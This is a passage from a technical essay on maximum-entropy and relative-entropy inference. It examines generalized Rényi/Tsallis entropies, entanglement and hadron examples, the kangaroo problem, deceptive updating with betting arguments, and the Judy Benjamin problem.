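Suppose we know only the average b of a quantity that physicists use in tests of Bell's inequality. It has the value 1 in one of four fully entangled states, −1 in another and 0 in the remaining two. Maximising Shannon's entropy gives a mixture of the four with weights

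(1 + b)²/4, (1 − b²)/4, (1 − b²)/4 and (1 − b)²/4.

Such a mixture is entangled exactly when one weight exceeds 1/2, which happens here when b exceeds √2 − 1 (about 0.414). But for b up to 1/2, a separable state with weights b, (1 − b)/2, (1 − b)/2 and 0 also fits the data. Jizba and Korbel take this state from a 1999 paper by Horodecki, Horodecki and Horodecki. Between 0.414 and 1/2, the Shannon form therefore gives an entangled state even though the data do not require entanglement, and someone who tried to use that entanglement for quantum communication might find it absent.

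For b = 0.45 the weights are:

| Method | Value 1 | Value 0 | Value 0 | Value −1 | Entangled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.526 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.076 | yes |
| Order 2 | 0.475 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.025 | no |
| The Horodeckis' state | 0.450 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 | no |
| Shannon entropy, separable states only | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.050 | no |

Jizba and Korbel recommend an order of 2 or more and say that the result is then never entangled. This is true only for b up to 1/2. Above 1/2, the first weight must be at least b, so every state that fits is entangled, whichever functional is used.

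This example concerns inference, since nobody is adjusting α to match a known distribution. It is a fair warning against treating the Shannon state as evidence of entanglement. But it does not test strong system independence, because that axiom covers only separate information, and b is the average of a joint property of the two qubits. Jizba and Korbel acknowledge that the measured quantity is not local. The example also depends on the principle that one should not infer entanglement unless the data require it. Someone who accepts this principle can apply it directly by searching only among separable states, as in the last row. These states form a convex set, so Shore and Johnson's framework allows this restriction.

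The letter goes on to argue that entangled systems will generally cause trouble, since separate measurements on distant qubits can have correlated results. Changing α does not help here. If the information concerns each qubit separately, every α gives a state that is a function of the sum of two quantities, one for each qubit, and such a state is always separable. In a fully entangled pair, each qubit by itself is completely random, so every α makes the two independent.

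### Hadrons from proton collisions

The second example uses hadrons, particles such as pions and protons, that come out of high-energy proton collisions. Physicists measure each one's momentum at right angles to the beam. Jizba and Korbel report that the best fits have orders between 1.05 and 1.10, with the mean transverse energy E as the constraint. They treat one hadron as the first system and the rest as a heat bath. The bath's temperature varies from one collision to the next, so the hadron and the bath are correlated when one pools the collisions. Their formula for the order is

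α = 1 + (⟨N⟩ − 1)/C,

where ⟨N⟩ is the mean number of hadrons and C is the heat capacity of the bath. Orders of 1.05 and 1.10 then correspond to heat capacities of 20 and 10 for each particle in the bath, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1.

These orders do not match the constraint. With a fixed ordinary mean, order 1.1 gives probabilities proportional to (1 − 0.1cE)^10 for some positive c, so no hadron could have an energy above 10/c. Averaging over temperatures instead produces a longer tail than an exponential. The long-tailed form (1 + 0.1cE)^(−10) comes from order 0.9. Somazzi and Garlaschelli give the general relation, which replaces α by 2 − α when changing between the ordinary mean and the P^α-weighted mean that many physicists use. The letter explicitly leaves such weighted means aside, so under its assumptions the fitted values of 1.05 to 1.10 correspond to orders of 0.95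 to 0.90.

The sign of the correlation confirms this. In a hot collision, both the chosen hadron and the rest tend to have high energy, so their energies are positively correlated. The letter's expression for weak correlation, ε = (1 − α)β²ΔE₁ΔE₂, where β is the inverse temperature, is positive for such pairs only if α is below 1.

Even with the right order, the example shows only a fit, because the physicists already have the measured distribution and choose α to match it. Caticha's reply to such fits is that relative entropy gives the same distributions under other constraints, and this is true here too. If one starts from a uniform prior and fixes the mean of log(1 + 0.1cE) at a suitable value, relative entropy gives (1 + 0.1cE)^(−10) exactly. Korbel shows more generally in his 2026 review that different entropies, constraints or dynamics can lead to the same distribution.

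This reply removes the evidence for a different functional, but it doesn't explain why one should fix the mean of that logarithm. The varying temperature gives a better explanation. Suppose the inverse temperature β follows a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is about 32 percent of its mean. Averaging the ordinary factor exp(−βE) over β then also gives (1 + 0.1cE)^(−10). Each collision can have an exponential distribution, and pooling the collisions produces the long tail.

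### The same family from Shannon's side

The letter starts from rules for inference, while *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson*, published in 2020, derives the same family from rules for measuring information. Khinchin's version of Shannon's axioms requires entropy to be continuous, greatest for equal probabilities and unchanged by adding an impossible state. The fourth axiom is a form of Shannon's rule for successive choices. Jizba and Korbel replace the addition in this rule with a more general operation, which is ordinary multiplication after a change of scale. Every measure that meets the new axioms is an increasing function of U.

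The order determines the posterior, while the increasing function only sets the scale. The Rényi and Tsallis entropies differ in that scale. The paper matches the new fourth axiom with two of Shore and Johnson's axioms, subset independence and the weaker form of system independence.

The two lists of functionals match, but that is not a reason to use them on correlated systems. The new axiom determines U only for systems that are already independent and, like additivity, allows a correlated table to score higher than the independent one. At order 2, the two suppliers have effective numbers of 1.47 and 1.72, and the independent table has their product, 2.54. The correlated table selected at order 2 has 2.63.

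### Estimating the order from data

None of these axioms determines the order α. In a journal paper published in July 2025, Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose estimating it from data. They first add an axiom for the family as a whole, requiring that the entropy of a uniform distribution be the same at every order. Tsallis entropy violates this axiom. For four equally probable states, it is 2 at order 1/2, 1.39 at order 1 and 0.75 at order 2. The Rényi entropy of the same distribution is log 4, or 1.39, at every order. Rényi entropy is the only member of the family that both satisfies the axiom and includes Shannon's entropy as a special case.

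The axiom matters for comparing orders, because without it a uniform distribution would look more informative at one order than at another. It does not exclude any posterior, because at a given order the two entropies differ only in scale. Oikonomou and Bagci make a similar distinction in their 2019 reply to Jizba and Korbel, where they object only to maximising the Rényi entropy, not to its other uses in quantum information theory.

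To estimate the order, Somazzi and Garlaschelli take repeated independent observations. For each α they find the multiplier that makes the observations most probable, and then they choose the α for which this highest probability is greatest. They tested the method on three samples of 1,000 values each, drawn from distributions with known parameters:

| True order | Estimated order | True multiplier | Estimated multiplier |
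|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

The method works as an estimator. In the third case the ordinary mean is infinite, so Jizba and Korbel constrain the mean weighted by P^α, which stays finite. But the weighted mean is not linear in the probabilities, and the distributions that share a given value of it need not form a convex set. They do not discuss the resulting problem, which is that Uffink's theorem, as they state it, covers only ordinary means, so the theorem that was supposed to justify the family does not cover the constraint used for this estimate.

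The samples also came from the same family of distributions that the method fits. Recovering the parameters shows that the fitting works, and it would work just as well without Rényi entropy. The fitting also uses far more information than a mean, because 1,000 observed values show the shape of the distribution, while the inspector had only a reported average.

Somazzi and Garlaschelli show that, for a single yes/no variable, every order α fits the observed frequency equally well, so records of whether one supplier was on time could never determine α. The engineer would need records of both suppliers on the same days, and these would show the correlation directly.

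At the estimated values, the average log-likelihood of the observations equals minus the Shannon entropy of the fitted distribution, even though this distribution maximises the Rényi entropy. Somazzi and Garlaschelli attribute this to the independence of the observations, whose joint probability they take to be a product, as Shore and Johnson do.

### Advice for practitioners

In October 2025, Ferro and colleagues, including Somazzi, turned this work into instructions for ecologists and economists. They recommend first finding out how the number of possible states grows with the size of the system. If it grows exponentially, they recommend Shannon's entropy. Otherwise, they recommend estimating α from data, comparing the results at several orders and reporting the choice. The first step can mislead, however, as random graphs show.

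In Ferro and colleagues' economic example, a trade barrier separates two countries, and there are separate data on what each produces and consumes. Maximising Shannon's entropy makes the two economies independent. Ferro and colleagues object that a pandemic, a war or a shortage of some resource could affect both, and they recommend a different order α because it allows correlation. Such events are a good reason to doubt independence. As with the magnets, though, they are a poor reason to change α, because the calculation would still contain no information about them.

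The ecological example goes wrong earlier. Two forest plots have Shannon entropies of 1.8 and 1.4, and an assumed mutual information of 0.34. Ferro and colleagues calculate the effective number of species in the forest as e^3.2, about 25, ignoring the dependence, and about 18 after correcting for it. (The second figure is closer to 17.) But the exponential of the joint entropy gives the effective number of pairs, with one species from each plot. The plots have about 6 and 4 effective species, so pooling them cannot give more than about 10. The calculation also doesn't use a generalised entropy, because the mutual information was assumed at the start.

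They also work through a numerical model, a chain of 100 bits with exactly four changes of value. It has about 7.5 million possible states, a number that grows roughly as the fourth power of the length. From 1,000 sampled values of the sum of the bits, they estimate an order of 1.82 and conclude that the data have revealed the right entropy. But they drew the sample from a power law, and the estimate reflects that choice rather than how fast the number of states grows. If they had drawn it from an exponential distribution over the same states, the method would have returned an order close to 1.

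In his June 2026 review, Korbel still holds that one should not assume a joint distribution is the product of its marginals when one knows only the marginals, but he spends most of the review on a different reason for choosing an entropy. Like Niven, he derives entropy by counting configurations, so systems whose counts grow differently can have different entropies. For example, the number of configurations grows roughly as n^n for coins that can stick together in groups, but may grow only as a power of n for an ageing random walk, which takes steps less and less often.

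This gives more guidance than a free parameter, because the count comes from a model of how the parts combine. It also requires knowledge the engineer does not have, since she has two separate reports and no model of how one supplier's delays are related to the other's.

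## Does silence about correlation justify keeping independence?

Shore and Johnson, Caticha, and Paris and Vencovská all multiply the probabilities of two systems when nothing connects them. Their critics reply that a report can omit a real connection. In the kangaroo problem, a third of the animals have blue eyes and a third are left-handed. *Kangaroos in Cambridge* cites the textbook author Sivia, who keeps the two traits independent unless there is evidence that a gene links them. We can test this default against conditioning with Bayes' rule.

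### Three people and nine kangaroos

A zoologist doesn't know how blue eyes and left-handedness are distributed among kangaroos. There are four kinds of kangaroo (both traits, blue eyes only, left-handed only, neither), and she regards every set of four shares that add up to 1 as equally probable. By symmetry, a single kangaroo has probability 1/4 of being each kind, so for one animal the traits are independent. She then learns only that 1/3 of kangaroos have blue eyes and 1/3 are left-handed. The share with both traits can still be anything from 0 to 1/3, and every value in this range is equally probable. Her probability that a kangaroo has both is therefore the midpoint, 1/6, so she now expects half of the blue-eyed kangaroos to be left-handed.

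A gambler treats each kangaroo as the result of two fair coin tosses, one for eye colour and one for handedness, so each of the four kinds has probability 1/4. He hears that a paddock holds nine kangaroos, of which three have blue eyes and three are left-handed. There are 84 ways to choose the blue-eyed three and 84 ways to choose the left-handed three, and all combinations are equally probable. The number of animals with both traits therefore has a hypergeometric distribution, with probabilities 20/84, 45/84, 18/84 and 1/84 for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 1, so an animal picked at random from the paddock has both traits with probability 1/9.

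The zoologist would still disagree with the gambler if she had learned counts, as the gambler did, instead of shares. If she heard about the same paddock of 9 animals, she would regard 0, 1, 2 and 3 animals with both traits as equally probable. The mean is 1.5, which is again 1/6 of the animals.

A geneticist knows that the genes for the two traits are on different chromosomes and is sure that the traits are unconnected. She does not know how common either trait is, and considers every possible frequency equally probable for each. Like the gambler, she expects one of the nine to have both traits.

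| | Probability that two animals are the same kind, before any news | Expected share of the nine with both traits | Probability that a tenth animal has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoologist | 0.40 | 1/6 | 0.19 |
| Gambler | 0.25 | 1/9 | 0.25 |
| Geneticist | 0.44 | 1/9 | 0.13 |

All three start with the same probabilities for one animal, but they already disagree about pairs of animals. The gambler and the geneticist get 1/9 because both were sure from the start that the traits were unconnected.

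### What the prior for one animal leaves out

Updating by relative entropy uses only a prior and a constraint. If the prior covers one animal, it is the same for all three people, and relative entropy gives them all 1/9. Any other functional would also give all three the same answer. No strictly convex ratio-form functional can give the zoologist's answer, because they all give values below 1/6. Her case therefore doesn't support the order-α family that Karbelkar and Uffink allow.

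It does help their criticism. The zoologist starts with a product, hears nothing about a connection, reasons correctly and ends with a correlation. Her original 1/4s were averages over many tables, nearly all with a positive or negative correlation, and these correlations cancel out before she learns the shares. When both traits have a share of 1/3, the midpoint of 1/6 is above the product of 1/9, so the correlation is positive. Had the shares been 1/3 and 2/3, the midpoint would still have been 1/6, but the product would have been 2/9 and the correlation negative.

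A defender of relative entropy can answer that the zoologist therefore had an opinion about correlation all along. Her flat prior amounts to a belief that two rare traits tend to occur together, and the correlation came from that belief. If we apply relative entropy to her whole prior, over tables as well as animals, the news about the shares becomes an observation, so updating follows Bayes' rule and gives 1/6. Shore and Johnson's axiom does not apply because this larger prior is not a product. Learning the share of blue eyes changes how probable she finds each possible share of left-handers, even though her expected share stays at 1/2.

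The defence works, but it makes the axiom less useful. The engineer with two suppliers gave each combination of deliveries probability 1/4. She should multiply the probabilities if she chose those numbers because she was sure the suppliers were unrelated. But if she chose them because she knew nothing, the four numbers don't determine what she should conclude from the two reports.

Someone who is unsure how two traits are correlated can still arrive at the product of their probabilities. Suppose she thinks the share of kangaroos that are both blue-eyed and left-handed is either 1/6 or 1/18, with equal probability. The average is 1/9, so for one animal the traits are independent. If she then sees two blue-eyed kangaroos and both are left-handed, her probability that the next blue-eyed one is left-handed rises from 1/3 to 0.47. Someone who had kept only the product table would stay at 1/3.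 Being equally unsure between the two shares justifies using the product as a best guess about one animal, which is close to Shore and Johnson's view of a posterior as an estimate, but it doesn't justify ignoring one trait when learning about the other.

*Kangaroos in Cambridge* also defends the product table by arguing that the correlated tables have lower entropy, so the rival functionals must have introduced extra information. But this argument uses entropy to measure information, and entropy is the functional whose special status is in dispute.

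### Large numbers of trials

The gambler's 1/9 is exact for any number of animals that allows shares of one third. When the news fixes a mean, conditioning agrees with relative entropy only in the limit. Suppose each component in a batch independently has 0, 1 or 2 defects with the inspector's original probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and she learns that the batch averages exactly 1.25. For a component picked from the batch, Bayes' rule gives:

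| Components in the batch | 0 defects | 1 defect | 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.214 | 0.321 | 0.464 |
| 40 | 0.248 | 0.253 | 0.498 |
| Limit for large batches | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The last row is the relative entropy posterior, which appears because Jaynes's counting argument extends to unequal prior probabilities. The probability that N independent draws from q have frequencies f is roughly exp(−N D(f||q)), so for large N the frequencies with the smallest D are by far the most probable. But the argument assumes independent draws with known probabilities. For two systems with a product prior, it therefore assumes the systems are unconnected, as the gambler is certain they are.

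The argument also covers only members of the batch. For a tenth kangaroo, the gambler stays at 1/4 because coin tosses are independent. *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a "poorly informed robot" from Jaynes's textbook. The robot gives every sequence of yes/no results the same probability, so its probability that the next result is yes is always 1/2.

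The gambler's assumption becomes hard to believe when there are many animals. *Kangaroos, Foster's, and E.T. Jaynes* (Timm, 2025) describes how Jaynes extended the kangaroo problem to a large population. The simplest maximum-entropy prior then puts almost all its probability on a very narrow range of shares, which may mean that it leaves out something we know, such as the animals' common ancestry. For a million kangaroos, the gambler expects the blue-eyed share to be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, so a reported share of 1/3 is more than 300 standard deviations away. He should conclude that kangaroos are not like fair coin tosses, and then he has no obvious reason to keep assuming that the two coins are unconnected. The geneticist doesn't have this problem because she never assumed that the coins were fair.

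Predictions for new animals require a prior over long-run frequencies. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, derives the maximum-entropy method from a prior with density roughly proportional to exp(−L D(f||q)), where f is the vector of long-run frequencies and L sets the strength of the prior. If L is large and the number of observations N is much larger still, conditioning on an observed average gives nearly the relative entropy posterior for the next observation. If L is much larger than N, the prediction stays close to q and the data hardly affect it, as with the gambler.

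This derivation builds relative entropy into the prior, and we could build in another functional instead. If we multiply the zoologist's flat density by the product of the four shares, the probability of both traits falls from 1/6 to 1/7. As we raise that product to higher powers, the probability approaches 0.130, the answer from maximising the sum of logarithms. Conditioning can reproduce either functional, so it gives us no reason to prefer one unless we have a reason for the prior.

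Porta Mana's other derivation assumes that the average of past observations is all one needs to predict the next. For the kangaroos, with a uniform reference distribution, only the counts of blue-eyed and left-handed animals would matter, not the number with both traits. Every table that fits this assumption is the product of its marginals, so the assumption already implies independence.

### Changes of mind that one can predict

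A wider objection applies even to a single system. Suppose a gauge reads −1, 0 or 1 with equal prior probabilities, and someone is about to learn its mean reading. Updating by relative entropy makes her new probability for zero the geometric mean of her new probabilities for the other two readings. This is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only if the reported mean is 0. So she knows before the report that her probability for zero will fall or stay the same. If she thinks it may fall, her current probability for zero should already be below 1/3.

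Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call a method deceptive if there is some event whose probability it lowers whenever the news changes any probabilities. They show that someone who uses such a method will accept bets that together cannot make her a profit. At a probability of 1/3, she will bet $1 on a zero reading to win $2. If the mean is then reported to be 0.5, her probability for zero falls to 0.268, and she will risk $2 against zero to win 73 cents. If the gauge reads zero, the two bets cancel, and otherwise she loses 27 cents. She could not come out ahead under any other reported mean either.

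The objection goes back to 1971, when Friedman and Shimony used a stronger requirement: one's present probabilities should equal the average of the posteriors one might reach, weighted by the probabilities of the possible reports. Ordinary conditioning always satisfies this requirement. According to Gaifman and Vasudevan, Shimony proved in 1973 that relative entropy cannot satisfy it if the prior is uniform and the report gives the mean of a quantity with at least three distinct values, unless one is certain that the report will change nothing. Someone who regards all distributions over the gauge's readings as equally probable raises the probability of zero to 1/2 on learning that the mean is 0, while relative entropy leaves it at 1/3. *putting in the numbers*, another LessWrong discussion, works out the case where the mean is 0.5, and she gets (1/8, 1/4, 5/8). Relative entropy gives a close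 result, (0.116, 0.268, 0.616).

Failing the 1971 requirement does not always make a method deceptive. One example is a gauge that reads −1, 0 or 2, because no smaller set of its readings has the same average as all three. Gaifman and Vasudevan instead use a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, but the method is deceptive for that die, because faces 2, 4 and 5 together lose probability whenever the reported mean differs from 11/3.

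Jaynes replied to Friedman and Shimony that probabilities of probabilities were not well defined in their problem. This does not rebut the betting argument, which requires only that the person can foresee which way her probability will move. A better reply is that people rarely know what kind of report is coming. If the report might instead give the frequency of nonzero readings, her probability for zero could rise as well as fall. But this reply fails whenever she does know, for instance because she asked for the mean.

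Gaifman and Vasudevan suggest another defence for Jaynes. In their interpretation, he used maximum entropy only to choose a prior, in problems where he thought he knew all the physical constraints. He updated on new observations with Bayes' rule, and if they showed that a constraint was missing, he would discard the prior and start again. This defence gives up updating on constraints, so it doesn't help Caticha, who wants one method for arbitrary priors and constraints.

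### Reports that expire, and data that become constraints

In *Entropic Inference* (2012), Caticha treats such conflicts as lessons in the proper use of constraints. His rule is to impose constraints together if they all still hold, as with the inspector's two reports, and one after the other if later information makes earlier information obsolete. In the earlier example of two correlated machines, both fail with probability 0.3, and each fails alone with probability 0.1. A report gives the second machine a failure probability of 0.7, and the inspector sees that the first has failed. The second machine's failure probability ends at 0.91 if she uses the report first and at 0.70 if she uses the observation first.

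Both answers can be right. If the report described the machine before anyone had checked the other one, the observation supersedes it, and 0.91 is correct. If its author already knew that the first machine had failed, both pieces of information apply at once, and 0.70 is correct. Caticha's rule handles this case well, but it does not help with the gauge, where there is only one report and so no order to consider.

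Before the update, someone has to turn observations into a constraint. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that users of the method usually set an expected value equal to the average in their data. He argues that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory and that other rules lead to very different probabilities. The usual rule does badly with small samples. Someone who has seen only one kangaroo, with blue eyes, would have to conclude that all kangaroos have blue eyes. After the same observation, the geneticist would assign a probability of 2/3 to the next kangaroo having blue eyes.

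Uffink also finds that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the choice of rule. In the paddock example, if "three of nine have blue eyes" is an event concerning those nine animals, relative entropy applied to the full prior agrees with Bayes' rule. If we turn it into the constraint that a tenth animal has blue eyes with probability 1/3, all three people would disagree with it, since they assign probabilities of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.36. Caticha accepts that it is not rational to adopt just any constraint and that one must first judge whether the information is reliable. The uniqueness theorem applies only after that judgement.

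A report may leave out correlation because of how someone summarised the data. Whoever examined the nine kangaroos could have counted those with both traits, even if the report gives only the two totals. The omission is no evidence about whether the traits are correlated in the kangaroos.

### Judy Benjamin

The best-known conflict comes from a scene in the film *Private Benjamin*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned into an updating problem in 1981. Judy Benjamin is lost during a military exercise. She gives probability 1/4 to each of two sectors of Red territory and 1/2 to Blue territory. She then learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the second sector. The message contains no information about how probable Red territory is.

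Let s be the new probability of Red territory. The candidates are (s/4, 3s/4, 1 − s), and their relative entropy splits into two parts:

s log(2s) + (1 − s) log(2(1 − s)) + 0.131 s.

The number 0.131 is the relative entropy of odds of 3 to 1 from even odds. The first two terms are smallest at s = 1/2, but the last grows with s, so the sum is smallest at a lower value, s = 0.467. Judy's posterior is (0.117, 0.351, 0.533), so a message about Red has raised the probability of Blue territory. Seidenfeld proved, in the revised version of a 1986 paper, that learning a conditional probability lowers the probability of the condition whenever it changes anything.

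Gaifman and Vasudevan use a bag of apples and pears to show how strange this is. Abe starts by giving equal probabilities to cheap apples, expensive apples, cheap pears and expensive pears. He then asks what share of one kind of fruit is expensive. Unless the answer is exactly one half, asking about the apples will make him think the next fruit is more probably a pear, and asking about the pears will make him favour an apple, so he can choose which fruit to favour by choosing his question.

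The two ways of treating the kangaroos also give different answers for Judy. Suppose she is unsure of both the chance of landing in Red territory and the chance of being in the second sector if she does. If her opinions about these chances are independent, learning that the second is 3/4 leaves the probability of Blue territory at 0.5. Suppose instead that a thousand soldiers landed independently, each with her original probabilities, and she learns that exactly three quarters of those in Red territory are in the second sector. A soldier picked from the thousand is then in Blue territory with a probability close to 0.533. Since the sectors were equally probable, such an uneven split is more likely when few soldiers are in Red territory. Its probability is 0.25 with four soldiers there and 0.0008 with forty. The message is therefore evidence that fewer soldiers landed in Red territory.

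Critics often argue that the probability of Blue territory should stay at 0.5 because the odds within Red territory are independent of whether Judy is there. Defenders of relative entropy answer that her prior contains no such independence. They also note that if the message rules out the first sector, relative entropy raises the probability of Blue territory to 2/3, the same value Bayes' rule gives when she learns that she is not in that sector. A method that kept the probability at 0.5 for all finite odds would have to jump to 2/3 in this case to agree with Bayes' rule.

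This reply shows that the critics need an extra assumption, but not that the assumption is wrong. Suppose Judy learns that the first sector is a lake and that the wind carries everyone who would have landed in it into the second. She should give the first sector probability zero and leave Blue territory at 1/2. If she instead learns that a scout has searched the first sector and not found her, Blue should rise to 2/3. Both pieces of news set the same probability to zero, so the constraint alone does not distinguish them.

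Defenders have also used a counting argument, in which they divide the map into many small squares of equal area and consider every set of squares that contains three times as many from the second sector as from the first. As the squares become smaller, the share of such a set that lies in Blue territory averages about 55 percent. This result supports raising the probability of Blue, though not to exactly 0.533, and it depends on giving every set equal weight.

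### Which things should stay the same?

Under minimal updating, Caticha keeps the independence of two machines with separate reports. For Judy, one could equally keep the probability of Blue territory. Members of the order-α family treat the two cases differently:

| Order α | Blue territory after the message | Are the machines still independent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | no |
| 1/2 | 0.517 | no |
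| 1 | 0.533 | yes |
| 2 | 0.556 | no |

The reversed divergence, at order 0, leaves the probability of Blue territory unchanged. Minimising it means maximising ½ log s + ½ log(1 − s) plus a constant, so s stays at 1/2 whatever the odds within Red territory. It also kept each system's separate probabilities in Caticha's 2003 example of two correlated systems that turn out to be independent.

Relative entropy is the only functional that satisfies Shore and Johnson's axioms, and it changes the probability that Judy is in Blue territory. So no functional that satisfies the axioms can both preserve independence and leave that probability unchanged. Caticha prefers to preserve independence because it is useful in science, but that reason doesn't come from the principle of minimal updating. Someone who cared more about Judy's case could follow the same principle and choose the reversed divergence.
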